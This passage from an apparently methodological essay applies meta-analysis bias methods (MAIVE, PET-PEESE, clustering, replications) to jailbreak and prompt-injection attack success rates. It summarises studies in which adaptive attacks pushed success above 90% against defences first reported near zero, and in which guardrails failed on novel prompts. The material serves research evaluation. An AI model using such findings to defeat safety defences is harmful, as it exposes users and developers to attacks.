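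The proposed remedy, MAIVE (the meta-analysis instrumental variable estimator), keeps only the part of the reported variance that sample size can explain. It first fits

SE_i² = ψ₀ + ψ₁/N_i + ν_i,

where N_i is the sample size of study i. It then puts the fitted values into PEESE (or PET) in place of the reported ones, and drops the precision weights. This removed most of the bias in the simulations.

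The evidence from real data is more mixed. Irsova and colleagues compared MAIVE with large preregistered replications on 15 topics in psychology. MAIVE was closer to the replication than PET-PEESE on six of the eight topics that had enough estimates and a strong link between sample size and variance, but across all 15 it was slightly further away on average. In 71% of 239 meta-analyses from economics and related fields, MAIVE gave an estimate closer to zero. That would be expected if spurious precision were common, but it doesn't prove that the smaller estimates are right. The 2023 guide, which shares two authors with the MAIVE paper, considered p-hacking of standard errors likely to be much rarer than p-hacking of estimates.

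MAIVE also requires sample size to predict the variance well. Sample size was a weak predictor in *Do Female Directors Raise ESG Ratings?* (2026), and MAIVE's corrected mean was indistinguishable from zero. Four ordinary regressions in that paper, with standard errors clustered by study, all showed substantial to severe selection.

### Why attack success rates are a hard case

The standard error of an ASR depends on the ASR itself. Suppose five papers each test 100 prompts and find ASRs of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Their standard errors rise from 3.0 to 5.0 points, only because p(1 − p), where p is the ASR, is larger near 50%. The regression gives a slope of 17 and a "corrected" ASR of −42%. If the papers had found ASRs of 50% to 90% instead, the corrected ASR would be 142%.

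Medical researchers face the same difficulty with rates. *The Incidence of Contrast-Induced Nephropathy and the Need of Dialysis* avoids the conventional funnel plot because it can be inaccurate when rates are extreme. Converting rates to log odds doesn't solve this. The standard error of the log odds, √(1/r + 1/(n − r)) for r successes in n attempts, is smallest at 50% and grows towards both ends, so it still depends on the rate, but in the opposite direction from the standard error of the raw rate. It is better to replace the standard error with a measure of sample size. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism*, a psychology meta-analysis, ran a second version of the asymmetry test using 1/N for a similar reason.

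Sample size works as a substitute only if researchers don't choose it according to the effect they expect, a condition that Irsova and colleagues list among MAIVE's limitations. Economists often have to use whatever data exist, but jailbreak researchers decide how many prompts to run and can run more if the first results are disappointing.

Even good sample-size planning can look like selective reporting. A team that expects a defence to cut the ASR from 60% to 20% needs about 20 prompts with the defence and 20 without it for an 80% chance of a significant result. A team that expects a cut from 60% to 50% needs about 380 of each. In both cases, the expected cut is 2.8 standard errors. If every team plans like this and its expectation is right, a plot of effect against standard error is a line through zero with a slope of 2.8. FAT then indicates severe selection and PET indicates no effect,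 although every defence works and every team published. MAIVE can't fix this, because it relies on the number of prompts, which also depends on the expected effect.

Spurious precision also occurs in jailbreak papers. In an earlier example, treating six versions of each request as independent halved the standard error, which would quadruple the paper's weight in a common-effect analysis. An analyst who tries MAIVE on such papers should use the number of distinct requests as the sample size, since counting every version would reintroduce the spurious precision.

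### A lopsided funnel from one group

Suppose eight papers measure the attack success rate (ASR) of the same attack, and no group withheld any results. One group wrote four of the papers, each using 50 prompts and an in-house judge that raises the measured ASR by about 15 points. It found ASRs of 56%, 58%, 62% and 64%. Four other groups wrote one paper each, using 400 prompts and an accurate judge, and found ASRs of 42%, 44%, 46% and 48%.

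The standard errors are about 7 points for the first group and 2.5 for the others. The regression line passes through the two averages, 60% and 45%, so its slope is 15/4.5, or 3.3. The ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.003, which would usually be labeled "severe" selection. PET gives a corrected ASR of 37%, lower than any of the eight results, including the four accurate ones.

| Treatment of groups | Slope | Standard error of slope |
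|---|---|---|
| Papers independent | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Cluster-robust, simple correction | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Random group effect, standard deviation of 8 points | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Separate intercept for each group | Can't be estimated | |

Clustering the standard errors by group makes the false finding look more certain, because only one group used small prompt sets and its residuals cancel. A random group effect works better. If its standard deviation is 8 points, the figure used earlier for differences in judges' leniency, the slope is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero. But the analyst has to take that figure from outside the data, because the four accurate papers agree so closely that the model would estimate almost no variance between groups.

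The last row best reflects what these data can show. A separate intercept for each group removes its judge's constant leniency, leaving only the comparison between that group's small and large tests. No group here ran both, so the data contain no information about selection. If the first group had also published a test with 400 prompts, and its ASR was again about 60%, an analyst could see that the judge, rather than selection, caused the high ASR.

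Accounting for clustering helps when there are many groups. In the simulations in *Evaluating meta-analytic methods to detect selective reporting* (2021), the usual tests produced too many false positives when analysts ignored dependence between results from the same study. Asymmetry regressions with robust standard errors or a multilevel model controlled the false positive rate, but rarely detected selection unless it was strong. For selection models, Citkowicz, Pustejovsky and Joshi (2026), in *Estimating beta-function selection models in meta-analysis with dependent effects*, found that intervals from resampling whole clusters had better coverage than cluster-robust ones. *Estimation and inference for step-function selection models in meta-analysis with dependent effects* notes that the uncorrected mean may be the better estimate when selection is mild.

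Few jailbreak topics have enough papers for any of this. Irsova, Doucouliagos and colleagues ask for at least 30 estimates from 10 studies.

### When authors test their own method

Most papers that propose an attack or defence compare it with baselines that the same team ran. The team has a reason to get the best out of its own method and less reason to tune the others. An attack's reported success rate can therefore be biased upward in its inventors' paper and downward in a rival's. Haghnejad and Farahati report an argument that selection matters less in contested fields, since results in either direction can be published. For attacks, this argument would hold only if the two biases were about the same size, and nobody seems to have measured either. An analyst can at least record who ran each method and use that as a moderator.

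Part of this bias comes from luck. If a team tries ten equally good versions of a defence, each on its own set of prompts, and reports only the best result, that result will be 1.54 standard errors too high on average, or 7.7 points if the standard error is 5 points. Testing each version on more prompts would shrink this part of the bias, so PET could remove much of it.

Other advantages don't shrink with more prompts. If a team tunes its own attack but runs the baseline with default settings, the unfair gap will be the same with 10,000 prompts as with 100. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using different models to guide an attack's search and to judge the final results, because an attack that has adjusted to a judge may get inflated scores from it. They disclose that one model did both jobs for two of their own eight attacks.

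*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) found that the measured benefit of a defence can depend on which text the evaluation passes to it. With the same attack, prompts, defence and judge, the benefit was statistically significant in three of four test conditions or in none, depending only on that choice. Funnel plots and selection models can't detect this kind of problem because it affects every paper with the same set-up, whatever the study's size, so researchers have to rerun the tests to find it.

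### What outside re-tests can show

The largest gaps come from defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-tested published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with adaptive attacks, which researchers tailor to each defence. The attack success rate was above 90% in most cases, while the original papers had reported rates near zero. Many of those papers had used a fixed set of known attack prompts. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) also found that the original tests of several defences included no adaptive attacks, and that such attacks greatly weakened some recent defences.

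New prompts alone can change a result substantially. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrails, models that screen text for harmful content. The most accurate one classified 85.3% of the full test set correctly, but only 33.8% of the prompts that didn't come from public datasets. Its developers may have trained it on the public prompts or on similar ones.

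These results are strong evidence that the published figures overstate how well the defences would resist a determined attacker, but much weaker evidence of selective reporting. A rate near zero against fixed prompts and a rate above 90% against adaptive attacks can both be correct, because they estimate different things. The original team may have reported every test it ran and never tried a strong attack.

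To detect selective reporting, researchers need to repeat the original test as closely as possible. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) shows how to estimate the chance of publication from systematic replications. Without selection, an exact repeat should come out higher than the original about as often as lower. If luck helped the original get published, the repeat will tend to show a weaker result.

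For attacks, the reproductions by Fang and colleagues come closest to such a test. Their average difference was 0.26 points, with a rough 95% interval from −2.4 to 2.9 points. Luck therefore probably didn't inflate the published ASRs by more than two or three points on average, unless the extra revision of attacks that fell short hid some inflation. The reruns kept the original settings where possible, so they can't show whether the original researchers picked favourable prompts or judges. Nobody seems to have done the same for a large set of defences.

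Even a close repeat of a study may test a different model. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found that 73.6% of the papers it reviewed on the security of language models did not identify the model version clearly enough. If the developer has since updated the model, the attack success rate can change even if the original paper was unbiased.

Re-tests can suffer from selective reporting too. A paper that breaks well-known defences is more interesting than one that confirms them, and researchers may choose defences they suspect are weak. So a meta-analyst can't simply subtract the gap between original and re-tested rates from the results of defences that nobody has re-tested. It is safer to pool results against fixed and adaptive attacks separately. A developer who expects determined attackers should give little weight to the fixed-attack estimate, however many papers it includes.
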